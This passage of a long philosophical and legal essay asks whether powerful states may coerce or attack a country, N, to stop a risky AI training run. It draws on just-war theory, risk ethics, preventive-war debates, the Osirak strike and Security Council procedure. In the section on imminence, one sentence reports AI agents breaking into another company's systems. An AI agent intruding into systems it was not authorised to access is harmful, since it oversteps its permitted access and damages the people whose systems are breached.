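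Chan and colleagues concede that other factors may slow progress. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as long training runs would delay it. A government could accept their whole argument and still think there is time to negotiate with N. That would not make N's run safe, but it would weaken the case for attacking before negotiating.

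People who agree that the danger is serious also disagree about a ban. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable response, and say that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how governments manage other risks, such as nuclear power. Chan and colleagues ask for milder measures, starting with better information about what companies are automating. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but did not ask it to use them yet. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers favoured faster global progress over the next five years, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Unless very different people answered the questions about risk and pace, many researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster do not want to slow down.

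They may have coherent reasons. Someone might fear that a ban would drive research into secret military projects, or worry more about misuse of existing models. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three main concerns for the next five years, the most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%. A limit on new training would do little about a model that criminals can already download. So even after convincing N's scientists that AI is dangerous, the powers would still have to show that this limit is a good way to make it safer.

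### Does disagreement rule out coercion?

An argument for N might run as follows.

1. One state may coerce another only for reasons that every reasonable party could accept.
2. The powers' reason for stopping N is their estimate of 1%.
3. N's scientists reasonably reject that estimate.
4. So the powers may not coerce N.

Inaction also imposes one party's estimate of the risk on everyone else. If the powers do not coerce N, a farmer in Chile has to live with a risk that N calls tiny and that her own government may consider a thousand times larger. She can reject N's estimate as reasonably as N rejects the powers' estimate. A rule that protected every reasonable dissenter from coercion would let the most optimistic country decide how much danger everyone else must face.

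Defenders of the argument usually answer with a presumption of liberty. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), held that people need a justification for interfering with others but not for simply living as they choose. This works well for religion, because a Catholic who goes to mass doesn't endanger Protestants and should be left alone if they can't agree about it. But the presumption doesn't cover what a person does to his neighbours, and N's run is more like the tenant's dynamite than the mass.

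Still, if the powers bomb the data centre, they will almost certainly kill people, while N's run will probably kill nobody. Uncertainty about the run therefore counts more heavily against an attack than against an embargo.

Disagreement also strengthens the case for a fair procedure. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree but need a common decision have reason to respect one they reached as equals, even if they think it is mistaken. N would have this reason to respect a decision by an assembly of states, but not one by the Executive Council.

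### Whether N's dissent is reasonable

On Christiano's account, a state may refuse a treaty only if its explanation does not contradict the vast majority of scientific opinion. N meets this condition because there is no such majority, but that does not make its estimate of a 0.001% risk per run a good one. By mid-2025, at most about 100 models had passed the threshold, and none had caused a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, 100 harmless runs show with 95% confidence only that the risk per run is below about 3%. N would need roughly 300,000 harmless runs to establish 0.001% this way, so it would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what its model can do or limits on what it could reach if it misbehaved.

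The powers can't derive their 1% estimate from the record either. If each of 100 earlier runs had carried a 1% risk, there would still be a 37% chance that all of them ended safely, so the record is consistent with the estimate but hardly supports it. Expert opinion also offers little support for it. The powers assign one fairly small run the same 1% risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast assigns to all AI worldwide by 2030, if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the median falls to 0.08%, and if 80 runs like N's shared that risk equally, each would carry 0.001%. The risk surely isn't spread so evenly, and the largest runs probably carry most of it, but N's figure is at least within the range of informed opinion.

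Self-interest could distort both figures, since N wants its model and the powers want to keep their lead. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development also called for blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing would probably judge the proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. As with the water company's warning about private wells, the remedy is to ask people who would gain nothing from either answer.

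A dissenter also has to behave reasonably. If N refuses to publish its tests, or can't name any result that would change its mind, it asks for respect that it doesn't show the people it endangers. The same is true of the powers if they keep their analysis secret and treat every run above the threshold as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Moral philosophers who study risk have found ways to judge N's run that depend less on the exact number. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), begins with everyone's right not to be exposed to danger by others. If that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive a car. Hansson therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a pedestrian has to accept some danger from traffic,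 but traffic also brings her ambulances and keeps her shops stocked.

The farmer in Chile gets nothing comparable from N. If only N's hospitals use the model, she has a complaint even when the risk is 0.001% rather than 1%, though a much smaller one. N could largely answer her complaint by sharing the model's medical benefits and letting foreign inspectors check the run. The coalition has just as much trouble meeting Hansson's test. An attack would expose N's neighbours to a risk of war, and an embargo would benefit N only if N received some of the safe computing time that the draft reserves for members.

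John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to danger can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. Someone who hides a trap in a field leaves others without a safe way across, even if nobody ever steps on it. Likewise, even if N's run goes well and the farmer never hears of it, she has lost something, because no choice she can make will keep her out of danger. At one chance in 100,000 she has not lost much, and a small wrong justifies only a mild response. Oberdiek also judges risks by the evidence available to a reasonable person, so neither government could defend itself merely by saying that it sincerely believed its own figure.

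### The numbers for Country N

Suppose a measure has a 10% chance of stopping N's run, and a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If the run has a 1% chance of causing that catastrophe, as the powers estimate, the measure averts 8.2 million expected deaths (8.2 billion × 1% × 10%). If the chance is 0.001%, as N estimates, it averts 8,200. By this arithmetic, a measure that causes fewer than 8,200 expected deaths saves lives on balance whichever side is right. If it causes between 8,200 and 8.2 million, whether it saves lives on balance depends on whose estimate we accept.

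The figures for expected deaths below are invented. The first assumes, as before, that N's model would save 300 lives in its hospitals, so a 10% chance of losing the model means 30 expected deaths. The last adds a 1% chance of a war that kills 10 million people.

| Measure | Expected deaths it causes | Net saving at 1%? | Net saving at 0.001%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing N advanced chips | 30 | Yes | Yes |
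| Broad economic sanctions | 20,000 | Yes | No |
| Attack that stays limited | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Attack that might start a war | 100,200 | Yes | No |

Denying N advanced chips is a good option on both estimates, and so is the earlier idea of paying N $30 billion to cancel the run. Even on N's figure, the payment would prevent 82,000 expected deaths at about $370,000 each, and American transport regulators have valued preventing a single death at over $10 million. Broad sanctions and an attack that might start a war are justified only if the powers are roughly right about the danger, so N can reasonably object to both. But given its own scientists' estimate, N has little ground for objecting to an embargo limited to advanced chips.

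Few people would accept the table's result for the limited attack, unlike its other results. It implies that N's own scientists should approve of an attack that kills 200 of their colleagues, because the attack would save 8,200 lives in expectation. On N's estimate, the attack has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, because there is a one in 100,000 chance that the run would be fatal and a one in ten chance that the attack would stop it. Even on the powers' estimate, the chance is only one in 1,000. The other 999 times, the attack kills 200 people and saves nobody. If the attack were sure to stop the run, the chance would rise to one in 100, but that is still a very weak reason for killing particular people who may have done nothing to deserve it. Police may stop drivers at random to test their breath, although most are sober, but they may not shoot a driver because there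 is a 1% chance that he is about to kill someone.

The wider objection is that even a tiny probability of a huge loss can be used to justify almost anything. If we also counted 100 trillion people who might live in the future, the measure would avert 100 million expected deaths or lost future lives even on N's estimate, and the answer in every row of the table would be yes. Anyone could then justify a war by inventing a large enough disaster.

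One response is to ignore very small chances. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that we treat a probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the day. By that standard, N's scientists could ignore the risk from their run, but the powers could not. But small risks add up. If 1,000 projects each carried N's risk and each government ignored its own, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1%. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every general theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive results. It sometimes recommends staking everything on a minute chance of a vast gain, it sometimes recommends passing up a vast gain to avoid a minute extra risk, or it fails to rank the options consistently.

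The world still should not ignore N's run. A risk of one in 100,000 is tiny for a single decision but not for a policy, and governments routinely spend money to reduce risks of that size. It is a good reason to inspect N's data centre and limit how many such projects the world allows, but a poor reason to kill anyone.

### The most confident government

Disagreement is also dangerous when any one of many governments can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish their work. If each decides alone, the most optimistic scientist can publish it even if all the others think that would be a disaster. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes this mistake.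 Bostrom and his co-authors think that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the group, and that someone who finds that only she is willing to act should take that as evidence that she is wrong.

This counts against N if other capable states have considered similar runs and rejected them as too dangerous. But companies have trained dozens of models of comparable size, so N is hardly alone in its optimism. The curse would count much more heavily against N if it wanted to try a method that every other laboratory had refused to use.

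Disagreement about the risk also counts against letting one party enforce alone. Article XII lets any single party attack, so the most alarmed member of the coalition decides. Suppose ten members are able to attack, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a deadly one. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 40%. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a mistaken attack would be less than one in 300,000. Requiring six votes would not reduce safety much. If each member had an independent 80% chance of recognising a project that really was deadly, at least six would recognise it 97% of the time.

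Those figures assume that the members judge independently, which is optimistic because governments share intelligence, including its mistakes. If ten governments had all read the same American report about N's data centre, their conclusions would be closer to one independent judgment than to ten.

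## Who may order the use of force

Requiring six votes out of ten would make mistaken attacks rarer, but it would not show that the ten governments had any right to vote on killing people in N. The just-war tradition treats this as a question of right authority, the requirement that whoever orders force be entitled to do so.

Right authority is one of six conditions that the just war tradition usually sets for going to war. Seth Lazar's *War*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the others as just cause, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good a war does must outweigh the harm) and necessity (war must be a last resort). Lazar thinks only proportionality and necessity are strictly required, and that the other conditions matter because they affect those two. A war with no prospect of success, for example, is usually disproportionate because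 it kills people for nothing. It is harder to see what authority contributes, since a strike on N's data centre would kill the same people and avert the same danger whether the Executive Council or a rogue general ordered it.

### Why princes could make war

Thomas Aquinas made proper authority his first condition for a just war. In New Advent's translation of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a private individual may not declare war because he can seek redress "from the tribunal of his superior". Medieval lords and towns often fought private wars over debts and inheritances. Under Aquinas's rule, anyone with a judge above him had no right to wage war, and only princes, who had no such judge, kept that right. Jordy Rocheleau argues that states are no longer in the princes' position. In his view, the UN Security Council should regulate force between states, and a lower body may act if the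 Council fails to, provided it can justify taking over the decision.

Hugo Grotius accepted more private force than Aquinas did, allowing it where no court could help, such as at sea. But in *The Law of War and Peace* (1625), he held that a public war needs the support of the sovereign power, and that sovereigns also have the power to make peace. A king's treaty binds his subjects, but a baron who settles a feud can't promise that his relatives will stop fighting. This matters because the losing side has little reason to give in if somebody else may attack it the next day.

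The draft AI agreement does badly by this standard, because it does not clearly let anyone offer peace on behalf of the whole coalition. Under Article XII, each attacking party announces its own conditions for stopping. If China bombed N's data centre and N accepted China's conditions, the United States could apparently still attack and set its own conditions for stopping.

### Is a just cause enough?

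Many contemporary philosophers would drop the requirement of authority. Parry (2017) explains their reasoning, and partly disagrees with it, in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*. Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe hold that killing in war is subject to the same moral principles as any other killing. There are two main ways to justify killing someone. She may be liable to be killed, meaning that she has lost her right not to be killed, typically by posing an unjust threat to others. Or killing her may be the lesser evil, because it prevents much greater harm. If every killing in a war has one of these justifications, nobody's permission seems necessary, just as a passer-by doesn't need a licence to stop a murder.

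Fabre thinks America's part in the Second World War would hardly have been unjust if Roosevelt had fought without the approval of Congress. She concludes that even individuals can have a right to wage war. But she requires insurgents who fight for a community to have good reason to believe that its members would consent if they could, and to let those members hold them to account afterwards. In his review of *Cosmopolitan War* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Uwe Steinhoff rejects these conditions because he thinks people may usually defend others who do not want the help. Daniel Statman, by contrast, complains in *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* that her theory would permit far more wars than the traditional one.

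Fabre's view removes the objection that nobody appointed the enforcing powers. But like the argument from risk, it removes that objection for everyone else too, and it extends even to private people. A group of hackers in Manila could claim the same right to use force against N's data centre or an American one. The powers would still have to justify each death they caused.

Defenders of the authority requirement have tried to show that permission makes a moral difference. Parry starts with a woman who is under attack and refuses a stranger's help. It seems wrong for the stranger to use force on her behalf anyway, since the life at stake is hers. If so, people who fight for others need the consent of those they fight for, and having authority could simply mean having that consent.

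The right to refuse defence is harder to apply to groups. Parry imagines ten kidnapped believers whose captors are torturing them. Eight refuse a violent rescue on principle, and the other two want it. He thinks a rescuer may go ahead, so a majority can't always forbid the defence of a minority. But most wars also endanger the people they are supposed to protect, which gives those people more say over whether force is used. If most of humanity thought a strike on N more dangerous than N's training run, the powers could not override their refusal as easily as a rescuer could override that of the eight believers.

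In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, Lazar counts the lack of authorization as a moral harm to weigh with a war's other harms. A strike that would be proportionate with authorization might therefore be disproportionate without it. On this view, a grave enough danger could still justify an unauthorized strike, but it would have to be somewhat graver than the danger needed to justify an authorized one.

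Benbaji (2015), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, offers the most detailed defence of requiring legitimate authority for war. He would give a veto to those in whose name a war is fought, to those it is meant to benefit, and to those who supply its resources and run its risks. Leaders can win fame in an unjust war at little risk to themselves. The intended beneficiaries are better judges of what the war is worth to them, and those who would bear its burdens have reason to look for a peaceful alternative. Leaders who respect these vetoes will therefore probably start fewer bad wars. Benbaji adds that people should share in a decision made in their name even if they bear none of its burdens. If Roosevelt had taken the country to war without Congress, the war might still have been just on Benbaji's account, but Roosevelt would have acted wrongly. Benbaji lets leaders disregard a veto that is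 clearly mistaken.

In *War by Agreement* (2019), Benbaji and Statman treat the international rules on force as a contract that states have accepted because nearly all of them are better off under it. A state that accepts the contract gives up some rights to fight that it might otherwise have. N never signed the AI agreement, but the United States and China signed the UN Charter, which forbids members to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

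### Guardians of everyone

If the coalition attacks N in humanity's name, then on Benbaji's account humanity is entitled to a veto. Nobody can poll everyone during a two-month training run, but a General Assembly vote would be a rough substitute. If the powers instead said they were defending only their own citizens, they would need only those citizens' authority, but they would have no better claim to give orders than any other country that felt threatened.

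Benbaji's reason for trusting those who bear the burdens also fails here. A missile strike on N would place very little burden on Americans and Chinese, so they would have little reason to ask whether it was necessary. The people with the most reason to ask would be N's technicians and neighbours, whom the Executive Council does not represent.

Rulers have often appointed themselves guardians. Grotius thought kings could punish grave violations of natural law, such as piracy and cannibalism, anywhere in the world, even if the crimes had harmed neither them nor their subjects. This doctrine suited governments that were founding colonies. David Luban, whom Benbaji quotes, says that no reasonable law of peoples can tolerate vigilante interventions, because it becomes hard to tell self-appointed saviours from mafias. He was writing about private bands and thought that states should do the intervening,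 but his worry also applies to two states that choose their own mission, judge their own evidence and answer to nobody outside.

The powers' soldiers also need an authority they can trust. Parry applies Raz's service conception to them. If a soldier's commanders meet its conditions for legitimate authority, their order can sometimes make it right for her to cause harm that would otherwise be unjustified. She must still disobey if the order is clearly mistaken or she has good evidence that her commanders are lying. A pilot can't estimate the risk from an AI training run, so whether she may bomb N depends on the reliability of the people who estimated it for her. The Council has no record from which she could judge their reliability.

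### Acting before the danger is imminent

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) defines preventive force as military action begun in anticipation of harm that is neither happening nor imminent, whereas pre-emptive force responds to an imminent attack. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) goes slightly beyond pre-emption, allowing a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel's first strike in June 1967 met this test, though a neighbour's growing strength alone would not.

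N fails Walzer's test for a legitimate target because it doesn't intend to injure anyone. It would fail the test even if its training run had a 50% chance of ending the world, which suggests that a test designed for armies does not fit accidents well. A defender of the powers could drop the requirement of hostile intent and argue that waiting would greatly increase the risk. Armies usually mobilise before they attack, but a dangerous model might give no warning, so by the time the powers could see that the danger was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

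This is a serious problem for any rule based on imminence. But the argument would justify an attack on almost any advanced AI project at almost any time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, China could have used the argument to defend bombing OpenAI's computers.

In "Preventive War" (2004), Luban rejected a general permission for preventive war because rivals can nearly always find a future threat in each other's strength, so each would have a reason to attack first. He made an exception for a state that is the likely victim of a rogue state, which he defined as one with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to act on both. A peaceful democracy that trains a medical model does not fit that definition. However, the requirement that the attacker be a likely victim would rule out few states in the case of AI, because everyone is a likely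 victim of a global catastrophe.

Lazar concedes in his encyclopedia entry that war could in principle be a last resort long before an enemy attacks. But in practice, he says, we nearly always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its side effects, so the law should keep its restrictions. Whitley Kaufman would allow preventive war only if the Security Council authorized it, according to *Preventive War* (2010), a blog post summarising his 2005 article. Kaufman cites Grotius among the thinkers who accepted preventive war with some caveats, but Grotius also wrote that the mere possibility of being attacked gives nobody a right to attack.

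Kaufman's condition makes sense even if the Security Council is the wrong body to apply it. Anyone can see tanks crossing a border, but a danger that may never materialise can only be estimated, so it matters much more who makes the estimate.

### The people in the data centre

Suppose the missiles hit N's data centre while 200 people are inside, including engineers, cleaners and guards. The traditional rules of war allow deliberate attacks only on military objectives, and a building where civilians train a medical model is hard to describe as one.

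McMahan's account of liability is less favourable to the engineers. He holds that a person who means no harm can still be liable to be killed if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat. His example is a careful motorist whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her to save himself, because she chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally do this. N's chief engineer also chose a risky activity, and she may have less excuse than the motorist if she has read the powers' warnings.

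But the motorist's car is already heading for someone. Even on the powers' estimate, the engineer's run would probably have hurt nobody, and if so, killing her would not defend anyone. If imposing the risk is itself wrong, as Oberdiek argues, that may be a reason to arrest her or destroy her computers, but hardly to kill her.

The others in the building have done even less. Fabre thinks that drawing up a regime's plan for genocide might make a person liable to be killed, but that voting for the regime would not. Steinhoff objects that a plan on paper is no more harmful in itself than a vote. In his example, three people each pour a different chemical over a victim, knowing and intending that the mixture will kill him, and all three are liable. He is right that a small contribution can be enough. But those three mean to kill, whereas N's engineers think they are helping hospitals, and the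 cleaners contribute almost nothing to the run.

The powers would therefore have to justify most or all of the deaths as the lesser evil. They could avoid nearly all of these deaths by warning N to clear the building, because they want to destroy only the chips. N could use the time to copy its half-trained model elsewhere, but it would still need enough chips to finish training it.

### Necessity, proportionality and escalation

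The warning is a good test of the requirement of necessity. Suppose a surprise attack has a 90% chance of stopping the run and kills 200 people, while an attack after a two-hour warning has an 85% chance and kills five. If we only count expected deaths, the surprise attack is better. If the risk is 1%, as the powers estimate, each extra percentage point of reliability saves 820,000 lives in expectation. Even if it is 0.001%, as N estimates, each point saves 820, so the extra five points would save 4,100.

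With eight billion lives at stake, this way of counting will nearly always favour the most reliable method, however many people it kills, so the requirement of necessity would hardly restrain anyone. Lazar notes that few people weigh harms so simply. Most think it matters whether we kill people or fail to save them, and whether the victims are liable. The powers should therefore accept a slightly less reliable attack to spare 195 people who have done little or nothing wrong, especially if they could strike the empty building again.

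Less violent methods, such as inspection, payment or a cyber operation, should come first. A cyber operation might corrupt the training without killing anyone. Cutting the electricity is less attractive if the same grid supplies N's hospitals.

A judgment of proportionality must also count what N and its allies might do in response. Unlike the coalition's members, they would have made no promise not to retaliate. Suppose one of N's allies has nuclear weapons, and the strike carries a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The strike would cause ten million expected deaths. If it has a 90% chance of stopping the run, it would avert about 74 million expected deaths on the powers' estimate but only about 74,000 on N's.

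The strike breaks even at about a 0.14% chance that the run causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. That is higher than the 0.08% in the Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress forecast for all AI by 2030. An attack on a state with a nuclear-armed ally therefore needs much better evidence than an attack on a state without one.

These calculations are also valid only if stopping the run ends the danger. If N rebuilds in secret, the powers may have delayed the danger by only a year and lost any chance of inspecting the next data centre.

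### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs. It attacked on a Sunday, when it expected the foreign workers to be away, and before the reactor held enough radioactive material to endanger the city. The raid still killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer.

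Twelve days after Israel's attack on Iraq, the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) uses the strike to illustrate a consensus among most governments, until the end of the Cold War, against using force before an armed attack was truly imminent. Those governments often broke the rule themselves. By one count cited in the article, states used force at least 200 times in those decades without explicit Council authorization or a plausible claim of self-defence.

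If Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had clearly kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb, many people would forgive Israel for acting alone. Dick Cheney, US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid for making that war easier. If Iraq had had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, the war might have been far worse.

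The evidence from Iraq is less favourable to preventive strikes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) and found that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that Iraq did not previously have. The programme was close to a breakthrough when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Dan Reiter had argued in 2005 that Osirak was never a promising route to a bomb, because inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed Iraq diverting material.

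The strike therefore probably slowed one route to the bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another, though nobody knows what Iraq would have done without it. N might respond in the same way. Its government wanted a medical model, but after an attack it would also want to be able to deter the next one, and it would know not to keep all its chips in one building.

### Accountability before and after a strike

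Buchanan and Keohane reject both a complete ban on preventive force and a right for each state to decide for itself when to use it. They think preventive force is justifiable only within an institution that protects weak countries from unjustified attacks while still allowing action against grave dangers.

1. A state that wants to use preventive force presents its evidence to the Security Council and answers questions about it.
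2. The state signs a contingent contract, which sets out in advance what it will owe if its claims turn out to be wrong.
3. The Council votes on whether to authorize the action.
4. Afterwards, an impartial commission investigates and compares what it finds with what the state claimed.
5. If the claims were wrong, the state pays penalties, such as compensation. If they were right, the states that opposed the action bear part of its cost.
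6. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would impose similar accountability.

The scheme is unusual, and sensible, in also holding opponents of action accountable for their judgement. A government usually faces no penalty if it votes against action and disaster follows, or if it exaggerates a threat that turns out not to exist. Under this scheme, governments on either side would have a reason to check the evidence.

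Steven Lee, in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), disputes Buchanan and Keohane's case for preventive force itself. A careful vote makes it less likely that people who are not liable to be killed will die for a mistake, but it doesn't take away their right to life. A critic could also doubt that great powers would pay the penalties. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Security Council said that Iraq deserved redress but did nothing to make Israel provide it.

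AI would also make the commission's job unusually difficult. Investigators can establish whether a country had a weapon. If missiles destroy N's data centre, they may be able to establish the size of the training run and N's safeguards, but not whether the finished model would have caused a catastrophe. Even proof that the model was harmless would not refute an estimate that it had a 1% chance of causing one. If the powers were penalised whenever a run was harmless, they would expect to be penalised 99 times out of 100 even when their estimate was exactly right. The penalties should therefore depend on whether the powers reported their evidence honestly and whether it supported the estimate at the time.

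With that change, the scheme would be much better than the draft agreement's review, in which the Executive Council judges attacks by its own members. It might even be fast enough for N's two-month run, if the states that have to vote agreed on the rules beforehand.

The two powers may like the fallback least. China, a founder of the Executive Council, could not join a coalition of democracies, so it would have no vote on the attack. N, the target, could join and might therefore have a vote.

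## What Security Council authorization adds, given the veto

The Security Council is the obvious place under the UN Charter to seek permission to act against N, and the United States and China already have vetoes there. N presumably belongs to the UN, as nearly every state does, so if the Council ordered it to stop its training run, N could no longer say that it had never agreed to obey.

### What the Council could order

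Members of the United Nations give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf (Article 24 of the Charter). They also agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Most of the Council's power to coerce comes from Chapter VII. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40), order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade and communications (Article 41), or take military action if it considers the milder measures inadequate, even if it has not tried them (Article 42).

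The Council still uses these powers routinely. In 2026 it unanimously decided that all states must keep applying its sanctions against the Taliban (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee*, 2026). The founders planned for members to sign agreements placing military forces at the Council's disposal, but none ever did, so the Council instead authorizes willing states to fight.

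A resolution against N could order it to suspend the run, declare its chips and admit inspectors. It could also forbid every other state to sell N chips or rent it computing time. The Council has issued similar orders about nuclear programs. In 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research, although Iran claimed a right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that year it ordered North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, to give up its nuclear weapons. A similar order would bind N even though it never joined the AI agreement.

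It is less obvious that training a medical model threatens the peace. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (Security Council Report, 2026) describes findings under Article 39 as political rather than strictly legal. The Council has made them about dangers that nobody intended, such as the Ebola outbreak of 2014, so N's good intentions would not protect it. The wording of Articles 41 and 42 is a bigger problem. Article 41 mentions "other means of communication", which probably covers remote access to chips. But Article 42 refers to air, sea and land forces, and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to cyber operations. Read literally, it lets the Council authorize states to bomb N's data centre but perhaps not to corrupt the training run remotely, even though corrupting the run would be far less likely to kill anyone.

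### Laws for every state

The Council could also make a rule for every state without mentioning N. On 28 September 2001, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting of about five minutes. The resolution required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Much of this came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass laws and maintain export controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Neither resolution set an end date for these duties.

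An AI resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 might require governments to license large training runs and control the sale of chips. However, Resolution 1540 did not restrict governments' own weapons. An AI resolution with the same limit would apply to a private company in N but not to a project run by N's government, so the enforcing powers would need something more intrusive.

Many governments already thought Resolution 1540 went too far. India, which was not on the Council at the time, warned that lawmaking by the Council would upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, which was a member, doubted that 15 states should legislate for the rest, though it eventually voted in favour. Egypt raised a similar objection in a 2024 debate on cyber threats. According to Security Council Report, it said the Council should not act as "a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive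 process.

One objection to the Council making general laws is that the Charter gave it the job of dealing with particular dangers as they arise. Another is that the five permanent members can block any law they would dislike having to obey, and can also block its repeal. Stefan Talmon replied in "The Security Council as World Legislature" (2005) that the Charter permits general rules as long as they respond to a threat to the peace and are proportionate to it. He may well be right about the law, but the moral objection is about who takes part. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 did better than those of Resolution 1373, because they negotiated for months and held an open debate at which dozens of non-members of the Council spoke, though the non-members still had no vote.

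The objection hardly applies to an order pausing one run for three weeks while inspectors examine it, because that is police work. A permanent worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP is legislation, so the Council should at least need the approval of the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, to impose it.

### Counting the votes

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971.

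If the United States and China agree, they need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. The two powers need the votes of four of the ten elected members if those three vote in favour, and seven if all three abstain.

How much protection this gives N depends on how independently the other members judge. Suppose the two powers are wrong and ask for permission to bomb a harmless project, and each of the other 13 members has an independent 30% chance of believing them and votes accordingly. The table shows the chance that the resolution passes. In the second row, five elected members vote with the two powers regardless of what they believe, because they depend on those powers for trade or aid.

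| | Unconvinced permanent members abstain | Unconvinced permanent members veto |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 judge for themselves | 6% | 1% |
| Five elected members follow the two powers | 74% | 3% |

If some votes are for sale, almost all of N's protection comes from the veto, which counts against the view that the veto is simply a defect. But this protection should give N little reassurance. Britain and France are American allies, and neither cast a veto in the 35 years after 1989, so N might depend entirely on Russia.

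There is good evidence that governments try to buy votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in "How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (2006) that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average when it joins the Council. In 1990, after Yemen voted against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, an American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this was the most expensive vote he would ever cast. The United States then cut off about $70 million in aid to Yemen.

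Even honest members may add little if they all rely on the same source. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously condemned the Basque group ETA for the attack. Spain's government had blamed ETA, but the bombers were jihadists. In N's case, members would be even less able to check what they were told. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. Without it, most members would judge N's run by what Washington and Beijing showed them.

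### What a vote in favour would add

Most obviously, Security Council authorization would make an attack on N lawful, when it would otherwise almost certainly be a crime. This matters morally because the ban on force protects weak states only if strong ones obey it, and because the two powers promised to obey it. Authorization would release them from that promise, but it would not show that the attack was right, since the Council could lawfully approve an unnecessary attack.

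Delegated consent is more promising. When N joined the UN, it agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a Council order to stop would rest on N's own promise, whereas an order from the Executive Council could not. That promise carries less weight because about three-quarters of today's members joined after 1945 and had to accept the Charter as it stood, and staying out of the UN is hardly a realistic choice. The promise also has limits, since Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, which the Council had created, held that the Council's powers have legal limits. Still, the Charter's ban on force has protected N throughout its membership, and N would have cited the Charter against the coalition, so it can't easily reject the part that binds it. If N is a dictatorship,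 its signature binds its people less, for the reasons that weaken any ruler's consent.

Authorization can also act as a check, because a government that must persuade rivals has to produce evidence they will accept. This adds legitimacy by making wrongful attacks rarer, but only to the extent that members judge independently. As the table shows, their independence can vary greatly even when the formal vote looks the same.

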